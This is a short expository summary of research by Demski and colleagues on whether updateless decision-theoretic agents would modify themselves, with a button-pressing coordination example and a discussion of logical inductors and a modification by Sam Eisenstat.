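Demski and colleagues prove that two kinds of updateless agent would not change themselves even if they could, which gives these agents a reason to keep to their policies. One kind chooses its whole policy at once by the prior. If rewards depend only on outward behaviour, any plan that includes self-modification has a counterpart with the same behaviour and no modification, so self-modification never gives the agent an advantage. But this argument covers only an agent that has already worked out its entire policy, which Demski and colleagues consider unrealistic for powerful agents.

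An agent can also work out each action separately, when it is needed, while still judging it by the prior. This is closer to an agent that has not computed its policy, and it can lead to a worse policy. Suppose the agent faces the same choice twice and, each time, remembers nothing of the other occasion. Pressing green both times pays $10, pressing red both times pays $5, and a mixture pays nothing. If the agent thinks it will press red on the other occasion with probability 0.9, green is worth $1 and red is worth $4.50, so it presses red twice. It would have earned $10 if it had bound itself to press green both times.

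Demski and colleagues therefore assume, among other things, that no such coordination problems arise and that the agent expects whatever its later calculation selects to be at least as good as the best action it can name now. Under these assumptions, the agent has no reason to bind itself, even though it does not know what it will choose. They admit that the second assumption comes close to requiring the knowledge it is supposed to replace, like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

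Logical inductors have part of what an agent needs to bind itself to a policy it has not computed. They expect their later beliefs about a hard problem to be more accurate than their present ones, as Garrabrant and colleagues require of a good reasoner. But combining them with updateless choice is difficult because the agent's policy would have to assign an action to each possible state of its beliefs. Those beliefs are prices on sentences, and a sentence that lists all of today's prices is far longer than any sentence that has a price today. A modification by Sam Eisenstat solves this problem, but Demski and colleagues only conjecture that a version of their result holds for agents that are uncertain about their own calculations.
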